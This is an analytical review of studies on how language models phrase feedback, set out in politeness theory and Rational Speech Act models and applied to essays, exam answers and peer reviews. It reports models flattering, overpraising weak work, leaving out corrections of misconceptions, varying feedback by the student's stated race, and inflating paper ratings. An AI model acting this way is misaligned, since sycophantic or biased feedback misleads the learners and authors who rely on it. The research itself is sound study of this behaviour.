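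In their second experiment, Zhao and Hawkins kept the 208 stories and removed the menus. They asked 156 people in the United States and Britain to write what the speaker would say, and collected three answers to each story. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct each wrote one answer per story, which gave 624 answers from people and 624 from models.

In one story, Jenny has written a poem and asks Karen about it. Karen gives it zero hearts and wants to be both informative and kind. One participant wrote: "You are talented. Put in more effort and it will be superb." A model praised Jenny's effort and the poem's potential, but added that "the rhythm and flow could use some improvement". The model's criticism is more specific, but the story didn't include the poem, so the model made up the problem with the rhythm. The experiment specifies how good the work is but not what its faults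 are, so it can measure tone but not whether the criticism is correct.

Negation was rare. Of the 1,248 responses, 527 used the pattern from the menus, "was" or "wasn't" followed by an adjective. Only 35 responses (6.6% of those 527, and under 3% of the total) used negation as a politeness strategy. Most of the 35 were about bad work, as in the choice task. Half the phrases on the original menu were negated, so the menu probably made "It wasn't terrible" look like a much more common way of softening criticism than it is.

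When the work was bad, models writing without the two menus often gave a compliment followed by "but" and a criticism or suggestion. Such sentences, which could not be built from the menus, resemble the paired comments that teachers write.

Zhao and Hawkins then labelled the responses with Brown and Levinson's strategies, and published the shares as a chart without percentages. People and models both used mostly positive and negative politeness, and off-record and bald criticism were uncommon. Brown and Levinson would expect more bluntness here, since someone has asked for an opinion. Blunt answers, such as "I didn't like the cookies at all", were a small part of the total even when the speaker was supposed to inform. This is partly because half the stories were about work worth two or three hearts, which left less to criticize.

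People and models differed mainly in their feedback on good work. As ratings rose, both used more positive politeness, but people largely dropped negative politeness while models kept using it. This gap was especially noticeable when the goal was to inform. People's behaviour fits Brown and Levinson's theory, since telling Jenny that her poem is wonderful hardly threatens her face and so needs little redress. The theory less easily explains why a model would hedge the same praise.

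Zhao and Hawkins worry that readers will take the hedging literally. Their example is "your analysis seems reasonably sound", which could mean that the analysis has specific weaknesses or could just be how a model expresses approval. They didn't test how readers understand such sentences.

### How large the difference is

Zhao and Hawkins measured the overall gap in strategies with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the proportions are identical. They also used it to check their model annotators and to compare other pairs of groups, and those comparisons give a sense of how large the gap is.

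| Groups of responses compared | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Zero hearts and three hearts | 0.286 |
| Informing and being kind | 0.180 |
| Both goals and no stated goal | 0.033 |
| People and models | 0.023 |
| Informing and no stated goal | 0.020 |
| Responses that raters preferred and rejected | 0.008 |

The difference between people and models is statistically significant but small compared with the other differences. The quality of the work changed the mix of strategies about 12 times as much as who wrote the response. Knowing that a response is about a terrible cake helps us predict its strategies much better than knowing that GPT-4o wrote it.

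A small divergence can reflect a noticeable difference in phrasing. Suppose people's labels were 60% positive politeness and 30% negative politeness, models' were 45% of each, and the other two strategies had 5% each in both groups. The divergence would be about 0.02. The measured divergence could come from one shift of that size or from many smaller ones, and randomly shuffling the labels would produce about 0.006 of it. It also combines feedback on good and bad work, so a gap that exists mainly for good work will look smaller than it is.

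The counts also depend heavily on the judgement of the people who corrected the labels, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's labels exactly matched the hand-corrected ones in only 34% of cases and GPT-4.1's in 36%. Zhao and Hawkins say that other researchers could reasonably label many cases differently, and they don't report how well the correctors agreed with one another.

Some of their coding rules could also produce part of the pattern. They count positive words as positive politeness, so "It was absolutely amazing!" gets that label even when the speaker gave the work three hearts and is telling the truth. Positive politeness will therefore rise with quality almost automatically. They always label "could" and "would" as negative politeness, and they also give that label to "There are a few places to improve", because it doesn't mention the person who made the mistakes.

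These rules matter most for work worth two hearts. When Karen gave Jenny's poem two hearts and wanted to inform her, one model wrote that "there's definitely room for improvement in a few places", which is accurate because two hearts is not full marks. One participant wrote only that the poem had merit and was pretty good. Some of the models' extra negative politeness may therefore come from mentioning small faults that people left out, rather than from hedging praise. This explanation doesn't work for three hearts, where the speaker had nothing to complain about.

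The human baseline is also mostly American, since Americans wrote 532 of the 624 responses. They used a wider range of strategies than the British participants, especially in positive politeness. With only 92 British responses, it's hard to say how different a British baseline would be.

In the first version of their paper, Zhao and Hawkins called the models' reliance on negative politeness "a fundamental misalignment with human communication patterns". They dropped that phrase from the published version and suggested that users may expect some distance from an AI system. The later, more cautious wording fits the evidence better, because the experiment compares how people and models write and can't show which way of writing is better.

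### Why raters preferred the models' wording

Another 156 people compared pairs of responses to the same story, one by a person and one by a model. They preferred the model's response in 66% of cases. The preference was strongest when the speaker's goal was to inform (72%) and weakest when the story gave the speaker no goal (58%).

The data don't show that people like the way models hedge. The preferred and rejected responses had nearly the same mix of strategies, with no statistically significant difference. Zhao and Hawkins also trained a classifier on the wording of the responses. It correctly distinguished human from model writing 83% of the time but picked out the preferred response 54% of the time, barely better than guessing.

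Raters may have preferred longer or more formal answers than people paid to fill in an online form are likely to write. Models favoured words such as "fabulous" and "excellent", while people wrote "awesome" and "great". Zhao and Hawkins also wonder whether raters overlooked the hearts and chose whichever response sounded nicer, but that can't be the full explanation. In a separate comparison, raters saw two responses from the same model, one written for the correct number of hearts and one for a different number. Always picking the nicer response would have been right only about half the time, but raters chose the correct one 76% of the time, and 71% when people had written both.

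The raters were also onlookers who read about a poem by Jenny and did not have to revise it themselves. Zhao and Hawkins acknowledge that "Your work is a bit lacking" may be more annoying to the person who did the work.

### How far the results apply to current chatbots

Both experiments asked a model to predict what John or Karen would say to a friend or acquaintance, not to give its own opinion of a real poem. In the second experiment, Zhao and Hawkins also told the models to answer in a complete sentence, "as short and concise as possible", so that length wouldn't reveal which answers came from models. Chatbots usually write several paragraphs of feedback, which leaves much more room for praise, hedges and suggestions. We can't tell from one-sentence answers whether longer feedback would make the models seem gentler or blunter.

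The models are also about two years old. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of either experiment on models from 2026, and Zhao's master's thesis from that year, a version of the Zhao and Hawkins study, uses the same models. The closest to a repeat is *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which gave the eight-phrase task, with one to five stars, to models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini. It found that changing the goal affected models more than it affected people.

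## Measuring the trade-off between informing and being kind

Brown and Levinson list understatement as an off-record strategy, but their list doesn't let us predict how often a speaker will choose "It wasn't terrible" over "It was bad". Yoon and colleagues tried to derive such choices from the speaker's goals. Their model of polite speech is a Rational Speech Act model, in which speakers choose words by considering how a listener will interpret them, and listeners interpret those words by considering why a speaker would choose them.

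### Informing and pleasing

The model starts with a listener, Bob, who takes everything literally. If Ann tells him that his poem was "not amazing", he rules out the ratings that don't fit the phrase and divides his belief among the others.

In the simplest version, Ann wants Bob to learn her true opinion and also wants him to feel good. Her score for informing is the natural logarithm of the probability that Bob gives to the true rating after hearing her. The score is ln 1, or 0, if he is certain of the true rating, and becomes more negative as he gives that rating less probability. Her score for pleasing is the rating that Bob now expects, on the assumption that people like high ratings. The truth doesn't affect this score, so calling a poem "amazing" pleases Bob equally whether it is dreadful or superb.

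The weight φ (phi), between 0 and 1, sets how much informing matters compared with pleasing:

$$U(w) = \varphi \,\ln P_{L_0}(s \mid w) + (1-\varphi)\, E_{L_0}[V \mid w]$$

Here *w* is the phrase, *s* is the true rating, $P_{L_0}(s \mid w)$ is the probability that the literal listener gives to that rating, and $E_{L_0}[V \mid w]$ is the rating he expects. People don't always choose the phrase with the highest score, so the model turns scores into probabilities with a rule called softmax:

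$$P(w \mid s) \propto e^{\alpha U(w)}$$

The number α measures how consistently Ann picks the best phrase. At 0 she picks at random, and at very high values she almost always picks the best one.

### A small case

Suppose a poem's quality can be 0, 1 or 2, and Bob thinks all three equally likely. Ann knows it is 0. She can say "bad", which fits only 0, or "not amazing", which fits 0 and 1.

"Bad" tells Bob the exact truth and leaves him expecting a quality of 0, so it scores 0 on both counts, whatever φ is. "Not amazing" leaves him split evenly between 0 and 1. Its score for informing is ln 0.5, or −0.693, and its score for pleasing is 0.5:

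$$U = \varphi(-0.693) + (1-\varphi)(0.5) = 0.5 - 1.193\varphi$$

The understatement therefore wins when φ is below about 0.42. With α set to 5, Ann's choices change like this:

| φ | Score of "not amazing" | How often Ann chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (only pleasing) | 0.50 | 92% |
| 0.3 | 0.14 | 67% |
| 0.42 | 0.00 | 50% |
| 0.6 | −0.22 | 25% |
| 1 (only informing) | −0.69 | 3% |

With meanings this strict, Ann can't call the poem "amazing" unless φ is exactly 0, because Bob would then give the true quality a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Yoon and colleagues instead treated how well a phrase fits a quality as a matter of degree. Suppose that Bob, on hearing "amazing", still gives quality 0 a 1% chance and quality 2 the other 99%. "Amazing" then scores 1.98 − 6.585φ, which is the highest of the three phrases when φ is below about 0.27. The understatement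 "not amazing" scores highest from there to 0.42, where Ann cares too much about the truth to lie but not enough to be blunt, and "bad" scores highest above that. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) likewise attributes white lies to the term for pleasing the listener.

The score for pleasing Bob depends only on the rating he believes he has earned, so Ann would get no credit if he could use her criticism to write a better poem. Yoon and colleagues suggest that a version of the model that accounted for future benefits might explain why it is often nice to be informative. The current score omits these benefits, though people usually ask for feedback on a draft in order to improve it.

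### Caring how one appears

A less trusting Bob would wonder whether Ann was just being nice. Yoon and colleagues call this Bob a pragmatic listener, one who infers the poem's quality and Ann's φ together.

Suppose Bob thinks φ is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.6, and goes back to strict meanings, so that "amazing" is true only of a quality-2 poem. A speaker with φ at 0.3 calls a quality-0 poem "not amazing" 67% of the time, and one with φ at 0.6 does so 25% of the time. Both always say it about a quality-1 poem, because neither of the other phrases would be true. If Bob hears "not amazing", there is a 57% chance that Ann is the kinder speaker, with φ at 0.3. If he hears "bad", the chance is 31%.

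He also gives quality 0 a probability of 32%, compared with 50% for the literal listener, because Ann could have said "bad" and didn't. In this small example, thinking about her motives makes his estimate of his poem's quality less accurate.

A speaker who anticipates such a listener can choose words for what they reveal about her. The full model therefore gives her three utilities, meaning three things she wants from a phrase:

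- **Informational utility** is the logarithm of the probability that the pragmatic listener gives to the true rating.
- **Social utility** is the rating he expects.
- **Presentational utility** is the logarithm of the probability that he gives to the φ she wants him to see in her.

$$U_{\text{total}} = \omega_{\text{inf}} U_{\text{inf}} + \omega_{\text{soc}} U_{\text{soc}} + \omega_{\text{pres}} U_{\text{pres}} - C(w)$$

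The three weights ω (omega) add up to 1, and *C* is a small penalty for longer phrases. In this version, φ is the balance the speaker wants to project, which may differ from the weights she acts on. If she wants to seem frank, she has reason to say "It was terrible", since nobody would say that to please. If she wants to seem both honest and kind, "It wasn't terrible" works better.

Yoon and colleagues first formalised the factors in Brown and Levinson's theory. They report that they saw the need for a wider set of goals only after finding that these factors did not fully describe the data from their earlier experiments. They also doubt that most politeness needs to be explained separately by deniability, because the speaker in their model becomes indirect even though its interests do not conflict with the listener's.

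They fitted the model to their participants' choices among the eight phrases and estimated these weights:

| Speaker's goal | Informing | Pleasing | Appearance | Projected φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To inform | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| To be kind | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Both | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

Appearance has the largest weight in every row, although the instructions never mentioned it. The full model explained 97% of the variance in people's choices, compared with 96% for a version without pleasing and 92% for one without appearance. These figures are close, but a test that penalises extra flexibility favoured the full model over its nearest rival by at least 50,000 to 1. Only the full model reproduced people's strong preference for "wasn't terrible" and "wasn't bad" when the work earned zero hearts and the speaker had both goals.

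The individual weights are less reliable than the model's overall fit. When Yoon and colleagues left appearance out of the model, the weight on informing for people told to inform rose from 0.36 to 0.82, even though the participants' choices were the same. Each weight therefore has to be interpreted in relation to the other goals in the model.

### Fitting the weights to language models

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) applied the model to chatbots in *Inside you are many wolves*, and presented a revised version of the paper in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They used three families of commercial language models and three levels of reasoning, the text a model generates to work through a problem before answering.

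| Company | No reasoning | Low and medium reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT-4o | o4-mini |

They also asked each model which ratings each phrase literally fits. If a model answers that "not terrible" fits a one-star cake, its choice of those words for such a cake doesn't show tact. They varied whether the feedback came from a character in the story, the user or the model itself, to cover different uses of a chatbot.

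With no stated goal, the reasoning models projected more concern for informing than the models without reasoning, with a φ that was higher by 0.23 at low effort and 0.21 at medium effort. The weights on the three utilities differed less consistently. Claude 3.7 Sonnet at low effort put more weight on informing and less on pleasing than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI's low-effort model also put more weight on informing, but the difference in pleasing fell just short of statistical significance. The Gemini models did not differ significantly in any of the three weights.

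The change is hard to attribute to reasoning itself, because the models without reasoning are different releases with different training. The cleanest comparison is between low and medium effort, where the model stays the same, and φ hardly changed between them. Perhaps a little reasoning is enough to produce the full effect, or perhaps the newer models were blunter regardless of reasoning.

Other research provides some evidence that reasoning has an effect. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of the truth. They found that reasoning generally reduced sycophancy in models' final decisions. However, models sometimes used their reasoning to justify a sycophantic answer, making calculation errors or one-sided arguments.

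Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, found that reasoning could also make models less honest. They fitted a similar weight to models acting as guides for tourists picking mushrooms. A guide might steer a tourist to the best mushroom by saying that spots are worth 2 points when they are worth 1. Asking models to reason first pushed them towards helpfulness, with very strong evidence in four of seven models, and most of the models told more falsehoods. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo stayed truthful throughout. The result doesn't contradict Murthy and colleagues', because "helpful" here meant improving the tourist's decision, which has little to do with sparing anyone's feelings. But it does show that models can shift away from pleasing people without becoming more literally truthful.

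### Telling a model to be kind

Murthy and colleagues gave the models the same three goals as people. When told to inform, the models put a high weight on informing and had a much higher φ than people. When told to make someone feel good, they had a much lower φ and put less weight on informing and more on appearance. When given both goals, their φ fell between these two values. In Yoon and colleagues' estimates, people's projected φ ranged only from 0.36 to 0.49. Murthy and Qian (2025), in *Using Cognitive Models to Reveal Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, conclude that simple prompts can easily make models give up some values in favour of others, whereas people keep more of a balance.

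The instructions may have caused part of this gap. Yoon and colleagues told people that Ann wanted to make Bob feel good "but not necessarily give informative feedback". Murthy and colleagues told the models that she wanted to do so "rather than give informative feedback", and repeated the goal in a system prompt, the standing instruction that sets a model's role. People given the stronger wording twice might also have favoured kindness more strongly. There is also no human baseline for the models' default behaviour, because every participant in the original experiment had a stated goal.

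Murthy and colleagues predicted that a sycophantic speaker would care a lot about appearing kind (a high weight on appearance and a low φ) and little about informing or actually pleasing the listener. When instructed to make someone feel good, all three model families moved to this pattern, most sharply between no reasoning and low reasoning. Reasoning was therefore associated with more informative choices by default, but with more sycophantic ones under this instruction.

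Because the models were told to please, this result doesn't establish that they behave this way unprompted. That instruction also makes the low weight on pleasing odd. A likely reason is that the goals are hard to separate. Calling every cake "amazing", for example, could serve either the goal of pleasing the baker or the goal of looking kind. Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that the weights in a model this complex can be hard to estimate reliably. They propose testing the pattern on language models deliberately trained to be sycophantic.

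### Where the weights come from in training

To see how training changes the weights, Murthy and colleagues trained two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on pairs of answers in which one was preferred to the other. The pairs came from either HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of human judgements that emphasise helpfulness and harmlessness, or UltraFeedback, a synthetic set that covers a wider range of instructions. They trained each model on each set using either DPO, which learns from the pairs directly, or PPO, which uses a separate reward model to score answers. This made eight combinations, and they estimated the weights at regular points during each run.

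Most of the change came in the first quarter of training. Training on UltraFeedback increased the weight on informing, and training on HH-RLHF increased the weight on pleasing, but neither dataset removed the initial difference between the models. Qwen kept a higher weight on informing and a lower one on appearance than Llama with every dataset and training method. The training method mainly affected φ. PPO brought φ to about 0.7 for all four combinations of model and data, while DPO raised it almost to 1 for Qwen and left Llama closer to a balance.

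Murthy and colleagues suggest that the starting model and its pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, may matter more than the preference data. Their experiments can't isolate pretraining, because the developers of both models had already trained them to follow instructions. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence. The researchers had reward models score every possible one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. One built on Llama gave its top scores to versions of "Freedom", and one built on Google's Gemma to versions of "Love", though the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. The researchers found the same leanings in the pretrained models on which the reward models were built. The study looked at values in general and didn't measure tact,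 but it makes it more plausible that pretraining has a lasting influence.

The Llama results need particular caution because the same model's choices bore almost no relation to people's in Zhao and Hawkins's version of the task, and the equations produce weights even for such answers.

### Fixed phrases and unseen motives

All of these weights describe choices among eight short phrases. As Zhao and Hawkins point out, models of this kind mostly explain choices from a small set and don't cover the variety of strategies people use when writing freely. For example, the eight phrases don't include a compliment followed by a suggestion, which language models often wrote when they weren't limited to set phrases. Murthy and colleagues tried to get language models to generate the alternatives, but the smaller ones couldn't produce a set that covered the full range of ratings.

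The menu also reduces informing to conveying a score. If the bus-lane memo deserves the lowest rating, a colleague who tells the planner it is "bad" is perfectly informative by this measure. The equations don't account for feedback that tells the planner what to fix, such as "accidents fell on the other streets too."

Even a perfect fit wouldn't establish a speaker's motive. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone can't determine what an agent wants, because any set of goals is compatible with any behaviour if the agent pursues its goals badly enough. In the softmax rule, for example, reversing the sign of every utility and of α leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Ann could therefore be a kind speaker who chooses well or a cruel one who reliably chooses the opposite of what she wants. Yoon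 and colleagues rule out the cruel Ann by assuming that α is positive, which is sensible for people but can't be confirmed from the choices alone.

A more realistic account also includes habit. *Bounded Rationality Limits Pragmatic Optimization in Politeness* proposes that speakers choose phrases based on both their practical payoff and what their community usually says. A language model learns from human writing, so it could choose "It wasn't terrible" because people often write that in similar situations, without weighing anyone's feelings.

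*Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) argues that language models have no social goals, so "sycophant" is the wrong word for them. The paper recommends "complacent" on practical grounds too, because people who think of flattery as a character trait may try to teach a model not to flatter when they should be examining the rewards that made flattering answers normal.

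## Model feedback on student work and scientific papers

In the experiments with imaginary poems and cakes, the researchers decided how good the work was, but someone who comments on real work has to judge it first. A mild comment may therefore mean that the reviewer softened a criticism, liked the work or didn't notice the fault. Several studies from 2026 compare model and human feedback on exam answers, essays or scientific papers. Their labels differ from Brown and Levinson's, so matching their results to the politeness categories takes some interpretation. Some also report a grade or rating, which gives an idea of what the reviewer thought of the work.

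### One instructor and three models

*Beyond Score Accuracy* (Zhao, Jiao and Xu, 2026) compared comments on 3,041 answers that computing students at a Spanish university gave to 50 open questions. An instructor graded each answer from 0 to 10 and wrote a comment. Three commercial models, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen-flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, did the same. They received the question, the student's answer and the instructor's ideal answer, but not the instructor's grade or comment.

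Zhao and colleagues searched the comments for "you cover" and "correctly" as signs of praise, "lack" and "missing" as signs of an omission, "confus" and "incorrect" as signs of a misconception, and "improve" and "should" as signs of a suggestion. The weakest answers in the table are those the instructor graded 0 to 2.

| Comments containing | Instructor, all answers | Models, all answers | Instructor, weakest | Models, weakest |
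|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 63.7% | 78–87% | 22.6% | 47–57% |
| Missing content | 77.7% | 60–89% | not reported | not reported |
| A misconception | 15.0% | 5–7% | 31.5% | 5–7% |
| A suggestion | 15.8% | 75–92% | 3.3% | 60–77% |

Praise beside a criticism is positive politeness, so the models seem to have used more of it than the instructor. The other rows are harder to match to politeness strategies. For example, "You didn't mention testing" and "You might have mentioned testing" both count as missing content, although the first is bald and the second is hedged. Suggestions mainly threaten negative face, and the models made far more of them than the instructor did. Their comments were therefore kinder about the answers but put more pressure on the students to act.

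Zhao and colleagues also scored the tone of each comment with VADER, a program that rates text from −1 to +1 based on its positive and negative words. For the weakest answers, the instructor's comments averaged −0.07 and the models' +0.17 to +0.26. For answers graded 8 to 10, the instructor's average rose to +0.45. The models averaged +0.37 to +0.40 over all answers, higher than for the weakest ones, so their tone must have varied somewhat, although Zhao and colleagues call it uniformly positive.

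These counts are crude. A search for "correctly" could count "you don't correctly explain this" as praise. VADER's word list treats "improve" as a positive word, so "this answer needs to improve" may get a positive score. Most of the models' comments contained a suggestion and few of the instructor's did, so words like "improve" may explain part of the difference in sentiment. The difference in praise is more reliable, because the models' comments included praise more often despite being shorter, averaging 23 to 28 words compared with the instructor's 59.

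### Kind comments and strict grades

Qwen-flash graded the answers 1.28 points higher than the instructor on average, so some of its praise may reflect overrating rather than politeness. DeepSeek graded them 0.55 points lower than the instructor, yet 83.5% of its comments contained praise, which looks more like tact.

The evidence is weaker for the worst answers. Zhao and colleagues don't report the models' grades for those answers separately, and a model has little room to grade lower than an instructor who gave a 0 or a 1. DeepSeek may have been strict with good answers and generous with bad ones.

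How much a student learns from a soft comment also depends on whether he sees the grade. If he sees 2 out of 10 next to "You cover the main idea", the number is a bald verdict and the words only soften it. If his teacher passes on the comment without the grade, the student may think he did quite well.

### Softened criticism and missing criticism

The difference in how feedback handles misconceptions may be more serious than the difference in tone, because a student can't correct a misunderstanding that nobody mentions. Suppose a student writes that a Docker container, a package for running software, is a small virtual machine with its own operating system. Containers actually share the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the machine they run on. An instructor might write, "You're confusing containers with virtual machines." A model might write, "You explain isolation well, but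 your answer doesn't mention the shared kernel."

The second comment puts an omission on record but does not mention the student's misunderstanding. The student could add a sentence about the kernel and still think of a container as a virtual machine.

Under Brown and Levinson's theory, a reviewer might point out omissions rather than misunderstandings because a misunderstanding makes the student look less competent, so mentioning it is a greater threat to the student's face. A student who left something out may simply have forgotten it or run out of time. A simpler explanation is that the models were given an ideal answer to compare with the student's and had to score the student's coverage and accuracy, reasoning, terminology and transfer of learning. Those instructions could lead to a list of missing points even if tact plays no part.

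Across all answers, the instructor's comments were more than twice as long as the models' and named misconceptions two to three times as often, so the rates per word were similar. For the weakest answers, though, the instructor named misconceptions roughly five times as often. Comment length can't explain a difference that large, especially as the instructor tended to write less about weaker answers.

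Zhao and colleagues had no separate list of the students' misconceptions, so we can't tell how many the instructor missed, or how many the models described without using a word like "confused" or "incorrect". The students were explaining ideas in words, and the results may not apply to code reviews, where a short, bald correction is normal.

Some older models included criticism in their feedback but kept it soft. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models' Educational Feedback in Higher Education*, Agostini and Picasso (2026) asked seven models from 2024 to assess 35 lesson plans by trainee teachers in Italy. Every piece of feedback contained praise. Depending on the model, 74% to 100% of the feedback criticised the plan's approach, but only 0% to 14% corrected an error.

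Even the corrections could be gentle. One model wrote that a learning objective "could be reworded to be more specific and measurable", which is negative politeness. Gemini 1.5 Pro's comment that another plan "does not contain a section devoted to critical reflection" was bald. The percentages are approximate, because GPT-4o classified all the feedback, including its own, and the paper uses one comment as an example of two kinds of criticism. The study also has no human baseline. Its prompt asked for constructive suggestions and said that the trainees had only two hours, which probably encouraged leniency.

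### Blunt corrections on school essays

Models look blunter when they comment in the margins of essays. Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, compared six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with 61 experienced American teachers of English who had written 3,021 comments on 448 school essays. Direct corrections, such as "Change 'their' to 'there'", appeared in 25% of the teachers' comments and 56% of the models', and commands appeared in 47% of the teachers' and 73% of the models'.

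Most of the corrections would count as bald on-record. The researchers counted softened forms such as "consider" and "you might" as commands, although Brown and Levinson would class "Consider adding more detail" as negative politeness. The 73% figure for models therefore includes softened suggestions as well as bald orders. Models also asked fewer questions than teachers, who used them in 27% of comments. Questions are a common form of negative politeness, though some of the teachers' questions invited students to think and others were indirect criticisms.

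The models' comments were blunt partly because of the kinds of faults they addressed. Mechanical fixes that needed no judgement, such as correcting a spelling, appeared in 73% of the models' comments and 48% of the teachers'. Pointing out a misspelt word is only a small threat to face, so Brown and Levinson would expect people to do it baldly. Teachers more often asked students to reconsider an argument or explain how two ideas fitted together.

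Some of the teachers' criticisms of content were also blunt. On an essay about driverless cars, one wrote, "This is not a strong conclusion!" GPT-5.2, which the researchers had prompted to vary its comments, wrote on the same essay, "Consider using an example from the article". A model can therefore produce more bald comments than a teacher while being gentler about the points that matter most. The study didn't compare how each reviewer worded the same criticism, which would be necessary to test this.

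### Praise that sounds formulaic

The linguist Ken Hyland doubts that chatbots can make criticism easier to take. His 2025 lecture on feedback illustrated the four ways teachers soften comments and discussed ChatGPT's response to a learner's short paragraph about going to the beach. ChatGPT called the paragraph "a lovely description", introduced several grammar corrections with phrases such as "Maybe change it to", and ended by telling the learner that she was doing really well.

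Hyland found the praise gushing and insincere, and wrote that "the whole tenor oozes artificiality". He also thought the grammar explanations were too vague to teach the learner much. In Brown and Levinson's terms, ChatGPT surrounded negatively polite corrections with positive politeness. It made the corrections on record and gave the right form each time, so the praise didn't hide them.

This is a single response that ChatGPT produced to demonstrate how supportive it could be, so it can't show how chatbots usually write. Formulaic praise also isn't unique to chatbots. Hyland shows that students recognise insincerity by quoting one who complained about a teacher's feedback that "there is always 'but' after the positive". Hyland also cites counterevidence, including a study in which ChatGPT graded essays more harshly than teachers did and another in which students split evenly between AI and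 human feedback.

*Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing* (Almousa, Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the strongest evidence that language models don't generally gush. The researchers compared teachers' comments on 1,966 paragraphs from three university writing courses with comments by six models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. They classified each comment by its main focus, such as mistakes, missing detail or praise.

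In the composition course, praise was the focus of 27% of the teacher's comments on first drafts, 38% on revisions and 85% on final versions. Each model's share was close to zero at all three stages. Praise was the focus of 42% of the teacher's comments to students with higher grades, compared with 27% for students with lower grades.

The models may still have praised the paragraphs in passing. One of the teacher's comments begins "Again, great details, but" and then asks how the details serve a central idea. Almousa and colleagues classified it by the question, so their count omits the praise. Such omissions would also explain how models could praise so often in Zhao and colleagues' study and so rarely in this one. Models seem to use praise mainly to accompany criticism or advice and seldom comment only to praise.

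In Brown and Levinson's terms, praise before a criticism is redress, but a comment that only praises a finished essay has no threat to soften. A student who is praised only before being criticized may reasonably start to treat praise as a warning. However, the figures for draft stages and grades come from one teacher, and another might save less praise for the final version.

### The same essay from a different student

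In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) tested whether a description of the student changes the feedback a model gives. They gave 600 essays by American eighth-graders to GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two Llama 3 models. Each model commented on each essay several times, with a different sentence about the student added to the prompt. In one version, for example, the student "exceeds academic standards in this class", and in another the student doesn't meet them. They then looked for words that were more common in the feedback under one description than another.

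| Stated description | More common | Less common |
|---|---|---|
| Low achiever, compared with high achiever | should, correct, error, unclear | consider, might, great, compelling |
| Black, compared with White | great, excellent, powerful | should, correct, unclear, evidence |
| Female, compared with male | consider, may, love, appreciate | specific, explain, contradict |
| Unmotivated, compared with motivated | let's, great, love, interesting | consider, correct, strengthen, clarity |

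The models worded their feedback on identical essays differently depending on who they were told the writer was. Supposed low achievers got brief, bald corrections, while supposed high achievers got praise and hedged suggestions. Doubt about the essays' quality can't explain why "might" was more common for high achievers, since the essays were the same. Students described as Black, Hispanic, Asian, female, unmotivated or learning-disabled generally got more praise and less constructive criticism than the students they were compared with.

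Brown and Levinson's formula accounts for some of this. Distance and power were presumably the same in every version, so any difference must come from the rank of the criticism. A strong student may have more to lose from criticism, which would be a reason to hedge it. The formula gives no obvious reason to criticise a Black student's essay less, unless the reviewer assumes that criticism would cause more offence. The researchers cite earlier findings that teachers, especially White teachers, overpraise minority students and withhold criticism from them for fear of appearing racist. Models may have learned the same habit from human writing.

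Words typical of feedback to low achievers made up 10.6% of the counted words when the prompt didn't describe the student. Describing the student as a low achiever raised that share by 2.4 percentage points, and describing the student as a high achiever lowered it by 4.3. Names associated with a race or gender had smaller and less consistent effects than explicit descriptions. The researchers didn't collect teachers' comments under the same conditions, and newer models may behave differently from the old ones they tested.

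### Endorsements in reviews of scientific papers

Peer reviews help separate tact from judgement because reviewers often rate the paper as well as comment on it. Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, had three models review 50 papers submitted to ICLR and 31 papers from the journal *Nature Communications*. They gave the models the versions that the human reviewers had seen, so the papers' authors hadn't already fixed the faults. They then searched the ICLR reviews for endorsements such as "highly recommend", "suitable for publication" and "significant contribution".

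| | People | GPT-5 | Llama 4 Scout | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR reviews with an endorsement | 44 of 192 | 16 of 50 | 47 of 50 | 21 of 50 |
| Average length of an ICLR review, in words | 454 | 3,447 | 1,893 | 2,579 |
| Average ICLR rating | 4.3 | 6.8 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Weaknesses mentioned per strength | 2.3 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Weaknesses with a recommendation | 69% | 100% | 98% | 97% |

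Llama often ended its reviews by recommending publication, although the prompt hadn't asked for a decision. This has the form of positive politeness, since it expresses approval after a list of weaknesses. But Llama also rated the papers very highly, averaging 8.0 for both the accepted and the rejected ones. Its endorsements are consistent with those ratings, so they look more like poor judgement than tact.

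The search for endorsements covered whole reviews, so longer reviews had more chances to include one of the phrases. GPT-5's reviews were more than seven times as long as people's, so its 32% is not clearly different from people's 23%. Llama's 50 reviews contained about as many words in total as the 192 human reviews, and the number of reviews with an endorsement was also about the same. But authors read reviews one at a time, so they would notice that nearly every Llama review recommended their paper. A phrase search could also count "this is not a significant contribution" as an endorsement.

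Newer models don't all inflate their ratings. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro review 300 ICLR submissions. ICLR had rejected a third of these, accepted a third as posters and chosen a third for talks, which went to fewer than 2% of all submissions. The table gives the median ratings on a scale from 0 to 10.

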